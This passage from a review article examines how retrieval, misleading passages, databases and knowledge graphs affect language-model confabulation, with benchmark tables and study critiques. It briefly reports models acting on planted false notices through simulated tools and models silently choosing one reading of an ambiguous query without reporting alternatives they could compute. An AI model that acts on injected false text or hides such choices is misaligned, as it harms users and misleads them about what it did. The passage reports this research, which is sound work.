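The results also allow a rough estimate of how much false text would cancel out the benefit of retrieval. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly unaided and 94.1% with a correct document. In one comparison, it kept 35.5% of its right answers when the document was altered. If it got nothing else right with altered documents, its accuracy with them would be about 17%, and retrieval would lower overall accuracy only if more than about 60% of the documents were false. Cattan and colleagues found little misinformation,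 so searches probably return far less false text than that on most topics, although false stories do reach live products. When a model already knows the facts well, retrieval improves accuracy less, so a smaller share of false documents is enough to lower accuracy overall.

### Missing and misleading evidence

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested whether instructions can make three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters abstain when a passage misleads them. The test has 1,000 questions, each with five passages in several matched versions. In the supportive version, the source dataset links all five passages to the right answer. In the degraded version, two of the five lack the answer. In the missing version, all five are on related topics but lack the answer. In the misleading version, one passage gives a wrong answer and the other four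 give none.

One question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The misleading passage replaces the name of the singer, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer and leaves the rest of the biography unchanged. Such a replacement was possible for 532 of the questions. The table gives the average share of questions that the models answered instead of abstaining.

| Method | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages |
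|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the context | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Same, but abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Same, but reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Second, unaided pass: abstain if the two answers conflict | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Second, unaided pass: abstain if a passage contradicts the unaided answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the evidence was missing, models that were allowed to abstain answered 1% of the questions or fewer. Permission to abstain worked much less well with misleading passages because the instruction concerns whether the context contains enough information, and a false passage does contain an answer.

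Across all five methods, 59.6% of the answers to misleading passages were faithful errors, which repeated the planted name or number, and 4.3% were right. The remaining 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and probably included some confabulations as well as answers taken from the other passages.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. That is a strict standard, because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly unaided. For most of the questions, a model had nothing in its memory or in the other four passages to contradict the false one. A person who had never heard the song would probably also have named Anne Archer. The study is therefore a better test of whether models detect false text than of whether they give up answers they know.

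The methods with a second pass give the model something to compare. In the first, the model answers once with the passages and once without, and the system abstains if the two answers differ and the model is reasonably confident in its unaided one. This prevented most errors but also discarded about half of the right answers the models had given with supportive passages. The main cause of this loss seems to be the models' poor memory, since a wrong unaided answer conflicts with a true passage just as it does with a false one. In a check on one model and one question set, Setiawan replaced the unaided answer with the correct one in the last method in the table. The share of right answers lost with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%.

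A model with a better memory should therefore lose less from such a comparison. Wu and colleagues tried a related method on GPT-4o, which chose between its answers with and without the document by comparing the probability it assigned to each. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on a mix of correct and altered documents. However, GPT-4o also kept a wrong answer more often when the document was right, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

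### "Answer only from the context"

Many retrieval systems tell the model to rely only on the supplied text. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how this instruction can affect the model's use of knowledge it already has. The study used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on a computer with 8 GB of memory. With passages, the model had to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. Without passages, it had to answer from its own knowledge. Each row of the table covers 147 runs, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

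| What the model received | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model could clearly answer most of the questions from memory, but it answered none of them when the passages were irrelevant. The instruction ruled out using memory, so the appropriate reply was "Not enough information". The same thing happened less often when ordinary retrieval failed to find relevant passages. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered that the American footballer Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with the retrieved passages it replied "Not enough information".

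Both the passages and the instruction changed between the first two rows, so the six-point gap cannot be attributed to retrieval alone. As Fasolino notes, telling a model to answer only from the context makes no sense when there is no context. Two more conditions would help separate the effects: irrelevant passages with permission to use memory, and no passages with permission to abstain. The gap is also uncertain because the 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions. Most of these questions concern famous subjects such as the Eiffel Tower, on which retrieval has little to add.

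Retrieval did better on confabulation than on accuracy. The system gave fewer right answers with retrieved passages, but also fewer wrong ones, about 15 in 147 runs compared with 24 without the passages. The instruction probably contributed to both differences by making the system abstain in some runs where it would otherwise have answered.

It may also have limited the damage from false text. Fasolino altered up to three passages per question by swapping names or numbers or by adding a "not". Of the questions the model had answered correctly with unaltered passages, it failed to answer 35.7% correctly when one passage was altered, 54.0% when two were and 72.0% when all three were. The paper calls this the "fooled" rate, but it includes abstentions. When all three passages were altered, 62.9% of all replies were abstentions and only 15.2% contained a false detail from the altered text. Across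 the whole test, the model also declined to answer in more than half of the replies that repeated such a detail.

### True and false passages together

Yigit-Sert tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. Unaided, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages per question. The passages were all from Wikipedia, or one, two or all three were replaced with false passages written by Llama. The prompt did not restrict the models to the passages, and told them to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows the share of each model's correct unaided answers that were no longer correct with the passages.

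| False passages, out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 42 of its 74 right answers when every passage was false, but it lost 28 even when none were, so the figure for three false passages greatly overstates the effect of falsehood. An automatic search picked the Wikipedia passages and nobody checked them by hand, so some may have lacked the answer. FaithEval also presents true and false passages together, but there is no baseline without false passages for GPT-4o-mini's drop on it.

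GPT-4o seems to have hedged most of its wrong replies when the evidence was weak, but stated them confidently when the evidence was false. Yigit-Sert rated the wrong replies from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive, and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with none. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong replies to the Wikipedia passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so at least 17 of the 28 were hedged. Its wrong replies to the false passages must have averaged at least 1.6. However, the ratings are one person's judgement and cover few replies.

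### Newer and larger models

Leading models share the basic weakness of small models, though not at the same rates. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger models on 450 factual questions, many about films and books. The "document" was a single false sentence placed before the question, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

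| Model | No instruction | Right unaided, and reminded of its answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 93.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 56.6% | 50.6% |

The middle column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly unaided, and the prompt repeated its answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still abandoned nearly all of its correct answers. The last column covers 100 of the questions, with a prompt that also warned that the document might contain errors. On the same 100 questions, when told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. The commercial models were no harder to mislead by default, but much better at resisting when told to. None of these studies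 gave commercial models irrelevant passages with an instruction to use only those passages, so it's unclear whether they would abstain as completely as the small Llama model did.

A bare sentence is an artificial document, and a model might take it as something the user wants it to accept. The scoring also looked for names in the reply, so it may have miscounted replies that mentioned the false name to correct it. When the models first answered a question themselves in a conversation and then read that a new source disagreed, Claude adopted the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 84.0% of the time. For the best-known facts, both figures were a little over 70%.

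Telling models to trust their memory also has drawbacks. *Task Matters* (2025) found that stronger reliance on the context can help or harm, depending on the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that when documents conflicted with what Claude Sonnet knew, the model failed to report roughly one in three of them as written. That would be a serious fault in a system meant to summarise a company's records.

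More capable models may be less likely to act on false text. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated tools and 196 false notices about matters such as payments and schedules. Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out the harmful action for 48% of the notices, compared with 91% to 99% for four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. The experiment measured actions rather than answers, and the models differ in more than size.

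A search agent could also guard against a false article by looking for a second source, but the agents tested in *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) rarely did. Shah and Ozgur built an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented events and organisations, and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy on 587 questions fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available. The model averaged 6.6 tool calls per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article, and its stated confidence remained high. In a small sample, the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

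The researchers had removed every question that GPT-5 could answer unaided in at least two of four attempts, so it had few correct answers from memory for the false article to displace. An unaided model that gave a definite answer about these invented organisations would be confabulating. An agent that repeats the false article, however, has a source for its answer, and a user who follows the link will find that the source supports it.

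## Studies of databases, knowledge graphs and curated collections

Most of the experiments so far gave models passages from Wikipedia or the web, or text that researchers had altered. Many organisations instead connect a model to a source they control. A curated collection contains only vetted documents. A database holds records in tables, and a knowledge graph holds facts as links between entries, such as (Georgia, capital, Tbilisi). Structure could reduce confabulation by letting a system look up an exact fact, and curation could reduce it by keeping out false text. Narrow coverage could also help, because a system that finds nothing on a topic has an obvious reason to abstain. Most studies change more than one of structure, curation and coverage at once.

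### A vetted cancer site, Google and no retrieval

*WikiChat* (2023) limited a chatbot to a trusted collection, Wikipedia, and commercial legal research databases work on a similar principle. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared a vetted source with Google search and with no retrieval. The vetted source was the Cancer Information Service (CIS), a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center and written by medical professionals.

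The researchers asked 62 questions in Japanese, 31 based on the site's own content and 31 based on posts from a public forum, Yahoo! Answers, about topics the site does not cover. They told every chatbot to admit when it did not know an answer. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims, including hedged claims that could cause medical harm.

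| Chatbot | Covered by CIS: answered | Covered by CIS: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CIS | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, CIS | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, Google | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4, unaided | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, unaided | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

On the covered questions, both kinds of retrieval greatly reduced hallucination. The two unaided chatbots hallucinated 27 times in total, the chatbots using Google five times, and those using CIS twice. On the other questions, Google helped much less. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 11 times with Google and 10 times without it, even though it declined to answer nine questions when it had search results.

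Overall, the Google chatbots hallucinated 22 times and the CIS chatbots twice. Of the 20 extra hallucinations, 17 came from questions outside the site's coverage, all of which the CIS chatbots declined. Most of the vetted site's advantage over Google therefore came from narrower coverage. The remaining difference, three hallucinations on covered questions, is too small to show that vetting the text helped. (The abstract gives hallucination rates of 6% and 10% for the Google chatbots, but these are for covered questions only. Across all the questions, the rates were 13% and 23%.)

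One question was which mushroom is most effective against cancer. GPT-4 named the turkey tail mushroom, both unaided and with Google. The CIS chatbots declined to answer, as they did for every question their source did not cover. GPT-4 with Google may have taken the claim from a web page, which would make it an error faithful to its source rather than a confabulation. Nishisako and colleagues blame unreliable sources for the Google chatbots' errors, but they did not check the pages the chatbots used.

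Declining to answer also reduces the number of answers free of hallucinations. GPT-4 gave 22 such answers with the vetted site, 22 with Google and 39 unaided. With the vetted site, it declined nine questions that the site covers. The study is small, uses two old models and relies mainly on one reviewer, who consulted a physician about doubtful cases. The questions that the vetted site covers also favour it, because the researchers wrote them from its content.

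### From a question to a query

The CIS chatbots searched text, but to use a database, a model usually has to translate the question into a formal query, often in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database runs the query exactly as written, so a mistake in translation can produce a precise answer to a different question.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give an example from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. The question asks for the number of accounts in North Bohemia with at least one transaction in which the partner's bank was AB. A model has to match "North Bohemia" to a region in the records and "partner's bank" to a column in the table of transactions. It then joins the accounts to their transactions and counts the result. A simplified query looks like this:

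`SELECT COUNT(account_id) FROM accounts JOIN transactions USING (account_id) WHERE region = 'North Bohemia' AND bank = 'AB'`

The query runs without an error and returns 2,260. But the join produces a row for each matching transaction, so an account with 40 transactions adds 40 to the count. With `COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)`, the query counts each account once and returns 55. A reply that there are 2,260 such accounts is well formed and comes from real records, but it is wrong. The mistake resembles the reasoning errors described earlier, since the records do determine the number of accounts. BIRD's answer key has 2,260, so the benchmark marks 55 as an error.

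Ambiguity can enter at each step of translating a question into a query. A knowledge graph has separate entries for the two Georgias, and the system must choose one before it can look up a capital. In a database, it must also choose a column. For a BIRD question about schools "in Riverside", the query returns six rows if the system reads Riverside as a school district, seven if it reads it as a city and 60 if it reads it as a county. A text search might return a page about the other Georgia or the other Riverside, but a query returns only results for the chosen reading, with no sign that another exists.

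A query can also find nothing. If a user asks how many times a company raised money in December 2018 and the table has no matching rows, `COUNT` returns 0, whether the company raised no money or nobody recorded it. Computer scientists use the term closed-world assumption for treating missing entries as false. The assumption is reasonable for a complete payroll but risky for a knowledge graph, because real graphs are almost always incomplete, according to *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026). Leung and colleagues' system made the same mistake with text when it took a lack of fundraising news to mean that a company had raised nothing.

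### Choices that models do not report

In an early test of ambiguous database questions, models rarely gave more than one reading. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) define a question as ambiguous if it has at least two valid queries that return different results. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can ask for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all gyms share. The researchers told models that questions might be ambiguous and asked for a query for every interpretation. The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 65% for clear ones. It found every reading of only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

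Those results don't show whether a model overlooked a reading or couldn't write the query for it. Xu and colleagues separated these possibilities by writing three versions of each request, one ambiguous and two that each specify one reading. For example, "the average rental price per day" can mean the average of each film's daily price or the average price divided by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first method gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50.

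Four models were tested on 204 sets of questions, each with an open version and two specific versions. The prompt asked them to state any important assumptions and to give queries for other supported readings. When a model could answer both specific versions correctly, it gave both readings of the open version in 58% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48% for GPT-6 Sol, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Luna. When asked directly for the readings they had missed, the models computed 72% to 94% of them correctly. The main problem was therefore that the models did not report alternative readings they were able to compute.

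The pattern also appeared on AMBROSIA, where these newer models gave all the readings of an ambiguous question only 12% to 28% of the time, even when they answered every clear version of it correctly.

Repeating a question may not reveal that a model has chosen between two readings. Xu and colleagues sampled five queries for each of 55 open requests, and no model's samples included both readings for more than 14 of them. Farquhar and colleagues' method detects answers that change between attempts, so it could miss a choice that a model makes the same way nearly every time.

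A better remedy was to decide first whether the request was open and, if it was, answer each reading in a separate call. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests with every reading answered by 29 to 63 percentage points, with no loss of precision on clear requests. Standard benchmarks give developers little reason to adopt this method because they accept only one reading. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, the four models' accuracy was 25% under the official answer key and 57% when Xu and colleagues accepted either reading.

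Models can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in conversations with a simulated user who had the missing information. When the models first classified the questions, they labelled about half of the ambiguous ones as answerable. They then asked for clarification in only 15% of conversations about those questions, compared with 80% when the researchers gave them the correct label. On the questions built from BIRD databases, the correct label raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 53.7% to 64.6%. Models given the user's meaning from the start reached 72.4%.

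The same models did better when a question had no answer in the database. Using their own labels, they gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of the unanswerable questions built from BIRD databases. One reason may be that a model can check whether a table has a column for staff, but nothing in the table shows that "recent" needs a date. The absolute scores are uncertain because two experts judged only 83.1% of a sample of the reference queries to be correct.

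These studies don't compare the systems with an unaided model. For private records, that comparison would tell us little, because a model without access to a company's accounts could only decline to answer or invent a figure. Access to the database clearly helps in that case, but the model's answer may still not make clear which question it addresses.

### When an entry is missing

Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, created the GrailQAbility test by deleting parts of Freebase, a large knowledge graph. Deleting a fact, such as where a researcher works, leaves a valid query that returns nothing, while deleting the whole "works at" relation leaves no valid query. Because the researchers knew what they had removed, they could tell a missing entry from a true negative.

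The three systems tested predate today's chatbots. The strongest was TIARA, whose original version was trained only on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, that version scored 59.0% for its final answers, but its underlying query, or its judgement that no query was possible, was right only 9.0% of the time. The two scores can differ because a system can correctly return "no answer" after looking up the wrong relation and finding nothing there.

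Training on unanswerable questions and adding confidence thresholds raised these scores to 91.3% and 69.8%, but the score for final answers to answerable questions fell from 82.8% to 76.0%. About a fifth of the unanswerable questions still received the right answer for the wrong reason. The systems returned labels and entries rather than sentences, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot would tell a user "nobody works there" or "the records don't say".

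The newer database tests don't show this either. Saparina and Lapata kept only queries that returned results, Xu and colleagues' generator rejects empty answers, and Sullutrone and colleagues removed reference queries that returned no rows. These choices make scoring easier, but they exclude the cases in which a model might report a missing record as a negative fact.

Some systems try to fill the gaps in a knowledge graph. Generate-on-Graph has the language model supply missing links from its parametric memory. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, warn that this can introduce hallucinated evidence. Their own system instead predicts missing entries from patterns in the rest of the graph. This relies less on the model's memory, but a predicted link is still a guess, and a user who sees it beside recorded facts may not be able to tell which is which.

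Models can reply incorrectly even when the graph contains the answer. In *KG-Guard* (2026), models abstained on only 1% to 11% of questions when the retrieved part of the graph included a correct answer. The study classed 38% to 47% of the replies they gave to those questions as hallucinated.

### What a graph adds

Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested GPT-5.4 on 510 complex questions about Wikipedia content. One version had no tools, another could search for passages by meaning, and a third had both this search and graph tools. The two versions with retrieval had instructions to answer "unknown" if the collection lacked the necessary information. Neo4j, which sells graph databases, sponsored the study.

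The table combines the study's finer categories. Its figures are medians from three runs, so a row may not add up to 510. The last column is calculated from the others.

| System | Declined | Nothing false, though perhaps incomplete | Some or all claims false | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 362 | 91 | 49 | 35% |
| Passage search and graph tools | 175 | 204 | 131 | 39% |
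| Unaided | 34 | 260 | 216 | 45% |

Both retrieval systems gave fewer false answers than the unaided model, largely because they declined more questions. Among the answers they gave, the share with false claims was only six to ten points lower, and even that difference may have arisen because they declined the harder questions. Adding graph tools more than doubled the number of both sound and false answers, so the system answered more often, but its answers were no more likely to be free of false claims.

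In *Independent study*, Jim Webber, Neo4j's chief scientist, reports that agents with graph tools were "80% more truthful". He is comparing their score of 63 with 35 for passage search alone, and the article omits the unaided model's score of 40.5. These scores include partial credit for incomplete answers. When any incomplete answer counts as wrong, passage search alone did best, at −31, followed by the agents with graph tools at −49 and the unaided model at −127. Webber also writes that the graph system "successfully answered over 65.3%" of the questions, but that is the share it attempted. It answered about 28% fully correctly.

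The study provides little evidence about knowledge graphs in the usual sense. Its graph links article titles, sections and paragraphs, which helps an agent navigate documents, but it does not store individual facts. The researchers excluded questions that their copy of Wikipedia could not answer and used a language model to grade the replies. They note that the unaided model had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training and would do far worse on private documents.

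*CRAG* (2024), the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues used, includes web pages and simulated knowledge graphs with 2.6 million entries. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the best unaided models reached about 34% accuracy on CRAG, and simple retrieval raised this to 44%. These figures don't separate false answers from abstentions or isolate the contribution of the graphs.

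In these studies, structure most clearly helps a system answer more questions, including questions about records that an unaided model has never seen. The vetted cancer site's advantage over Google comes mostly from its narrower coverage. The evidence for curation itself is weaker. It consists of a few replies about cancer and Xie and colleagues' finding that models abstained less with the open web than with Wikipedia, which differs from the web in size as well as quality. None of these studies compares vetted and unvetted collections that cover the same topics, and none gives a model the same facts as text and as a graph while also testing it unaided. For ambiguous questions, none even compares a knowledge graph with an unaided model.

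## Benchmarks of long answers with search on and off

Web search has nearly solved short factual questions with one clear answer. GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement. Long answers are harder. An explanation of a legal rule or a treatment contains many separate claims, and few readers check them all. HalluHard, a benchmark from Fan and colleagues, tests such answers and includes results for two models with search both on and off.

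### How HalluHard works

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with few citations and half with more than 1,000. It also wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

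Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question, then another language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups, each based on the conversation so far. A model therefore gets the same opening question with search on and off, but different follow-ups. Every question except those about programming comes with an instruction to cite a source next to each factual claim.

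In law, research and medicine, a program extracts the claims that cite a source, and a judging system searches the web for each source up to five times. It opens web pages and PDFs and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the whole claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real, but the claim fails because SimpleQA's designers wanted answers that would not change over time.

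The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For each model, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per field and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. Code rarely comes with citations, so the programming judge checks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. A single one fails the whole answer, so the programming rate is a share of 600 answers rather than of claims.

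To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of claims for whether the source existed and 87.9% for whether it supported the claim. On the same two questions, the students matched each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of claims. In a check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% for existence and 86% for support. The paper reports no such check for medicine or programming.

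Many disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645 and the model had written 644. It rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample classroom questions that aren't in the book. The judge could also be too lenient. When checking a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", it accepted a general rule about puns that the court had not stated.

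### What search changed

The table shows hallucination rates in percent, first without search and then with it.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search cut the average rate by half for Opus and by almost a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned, and open models because their interfaces had no built-in search.

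GPT-5.2-thinking did 2.1 points worse on legal questions with search, but that difference is too small to prove that search did harm. Without search, its rate on these questions varied by more than that with reasoning effort alone. It was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate on legal questions fell by almost 12 points with search, so search does not seem to fail on legal questions in general.

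Opus failed on 174 of the 600 programming answers with search and 154 without it. The rates for each language imply that 13 of the 20 extra failures were in Elixir and none were in R. GPT-5.2-thinking improved with search in all four languages. Search therefore clearly helped GPT-5.2-thinking with programming but had no reliable effect on Opus.

The high rates outside programming don't mean that most of the models' facts were false. A true claim fails if its citation has the wrong year, or if the source supports only part of the claim. If a model invents a citation for a true claim, only the citation is confabulated. The test favours search because a model with search can copy a citation from a page, while an unaided model has to recall it from memory. That is reasonable for a lawyer or doctor who needs to check the source, but the fall in the rate with search probably overstates the fall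 in false claims about law or medicine.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source did not exist as cited and how often it failed to support the claim. These figures overlap because the judge was told to fail a claim on content as well when its source couldn't be found. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the share of claims with a real source that doesn't support them. Each cell shows the percentage of claims, first without search and then with it.

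| Result for the claim | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist as cited | 28.1 → 6.4 | 38.6 → 7.0 |
| Source exists but does not support the claim | 47.2 → 46.2 | 45.4 → 22.6 |
| Source exists and supports the claim | 24.7 → 47.4 | 16.0 → 70.4 |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But for GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them hardly changed, partly because search gave many claims a real source for the first time, and some of those sources didn't support the claims. Among claims with a real source, the share not supported by that source fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

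A reader who follows GPT-5.2-thinking's references will therefore nearly always find a real document, but about half the time it won't fully support the claim. Incomplete support is harder to notice than an invented title, which a quick search would expose.

One cause may be that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model might then find the right paper but get only a summary, which is another case of insufficient context. Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference between them. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier for a model to read.

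Models can also repeat incorrect references later in a conversation. In tests of seven model versions without search, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question appeared again in later answers. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine but fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-ups there narrowed a broad request. A wrong assumption about what the user meant could carry over in the same way, although HalluHard doesn't measure that.

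### Obscure and invented items

Fan and colleagues separately tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions. In art and research, half the questions were about real but obscure items, such as paintings from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half used the same templates for items that don't exist. For example, one question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work.

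The models abstained more often on the invented items and made up more answers about the obscure ones. This is probably because an invented title doesn't appear in the training data, while an obscure one appears often enough to prompt a guess. The explanation fits the experiments on Gemma and Claude, in which recognising a name made a model less likely to decline to answer. The result also suggests that tests built on invented names may overestimate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

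Search should help most with the obscure items, such as the size of a painting, which a gallery's website may give. For an invented item, a search can return only pages about other things, and a model may wrongly base its answer on one of them. Kimi K2 did something similar when it searched for Atlantis and replied with coordinates in Mauritania.

GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models abstained less. The fall in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models is therefore not universal.

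### What HalluHard can show about ambiguity

Few of the questions are ambiguous by design, but some leave out information that matters. One describes a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that, the night before the assault, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother in a distant city. The task is to decide whether this testimony is admissible, but the question names no country or court. A reply that assumed American federal law without saying so would pass if the rules it cited supported its claims. A medical answer based on one country's guidelines would also pass, even if another country's guidelines contradicted them.

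HalluHard gives no credit for pointing out such problems. The legal extraction instructions exclude hedges and expressions of uncertainty, so a reply gains nothing by first asking which court is involved. A reply that makes no cited claims adds nothing to the rate. The benchmark therefore can't show whether search makes models more or less willing to abstain. Its results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that models with web search abstained less on unanswerable questions. Search could make a model's claims better supported while also leading it to make claims it should have withheld.

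The judge is much stricter about ambiguous citations. Its instructions are to fail any reference that could fit several works if nothing identifies the right one. When the students labelled references that gave only an author and a year, one sometimes accepted a plausible match that the other rejected, but in those cases both agreed that the source did not support the claim.

The programming questions come closer to testing how models handle a false premise. One asks for five Scala libraries that use a "gossip protocol", a method for keeping a group of computers in sync. If fewer than five exist, a good answer lists those and says there are no more. A model that invents libraries to complete the list has confabulated, and the judge should catch it. But the published rates don't separate these requests from ordinary ones, so they can't show whether search helps more or less when the premise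 is false.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI published hallucination rates with search on and off when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five models, and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers the same five and two others. Both charts include FActScore, which checks biographies one fact at a time, and LongFact, which asks for long answers about concepts or particular things such as people and places.

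On the biographies, every model had a hallucination rate of at least 3.7% without browsing, and the highest rate was 37.7%. With browsing, three of the five models had rates of 2.1% or less, so browsing must have lowered the rate for those three. The highest rate with browsing was 5.7%.

The results for LongFact's concept questions are less favourable to browsing. Without it, six of the seven models had rates of 2.3% or less, and the seventh had 5.9%. With it, two models had 3.1% and 4.5%. At least one of these two must have done worse with browsing, since only one model had been above 2.3% without it. The increase may be small, but it fits the formula for when retrieval helps, since a model that already makes very few errors has little to gain.

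The choice of questions and grading method can affect measured hallucination rates far more than search does. Without browsing, no model in OpenAI's chart had a hallucination rate above 9.6% on either part of LongFact. GPT-5-thinking, which is in that chart, averaged 64.8% on HalluHard without search. LongFact's topics are well documented online, while HalluHard covers more specialised material and requires citations. Neither figure is a general estimate of how often the model makes things up.

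OpenAI's figures for a newer model show how uncertain such rates can be. Its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. About three hours later, OpenAI changed this to 2%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese account of a Fortune report. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI restored the original figures after people confronted it with screenshots, according to 新智元's more sensational article, *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026).

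An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the test software and the run. For a model with a rate of 4%, that variation could be as large as the rate. The published reports also give only one figure per model at a time, with no matching run to show the effect of turning search on or off.

### Scores that look like paired comparisons

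The memory and search scores in Google's FACTS suite, from Cheng and colleagues, come from different questions. The full headline of Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also includes the claim that the benchmark "Shows Search Tools Help". Search probably does help with such questions, but the difference between these two scores doesn't measure how much. Hacks/Hackers also notes that Google built the benchmark and its model ranks first. Google's researchers took some precautions, such as keeping part of the test private and accepting models from other companies.

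AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often an unaided model guesses when it doesn't know. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

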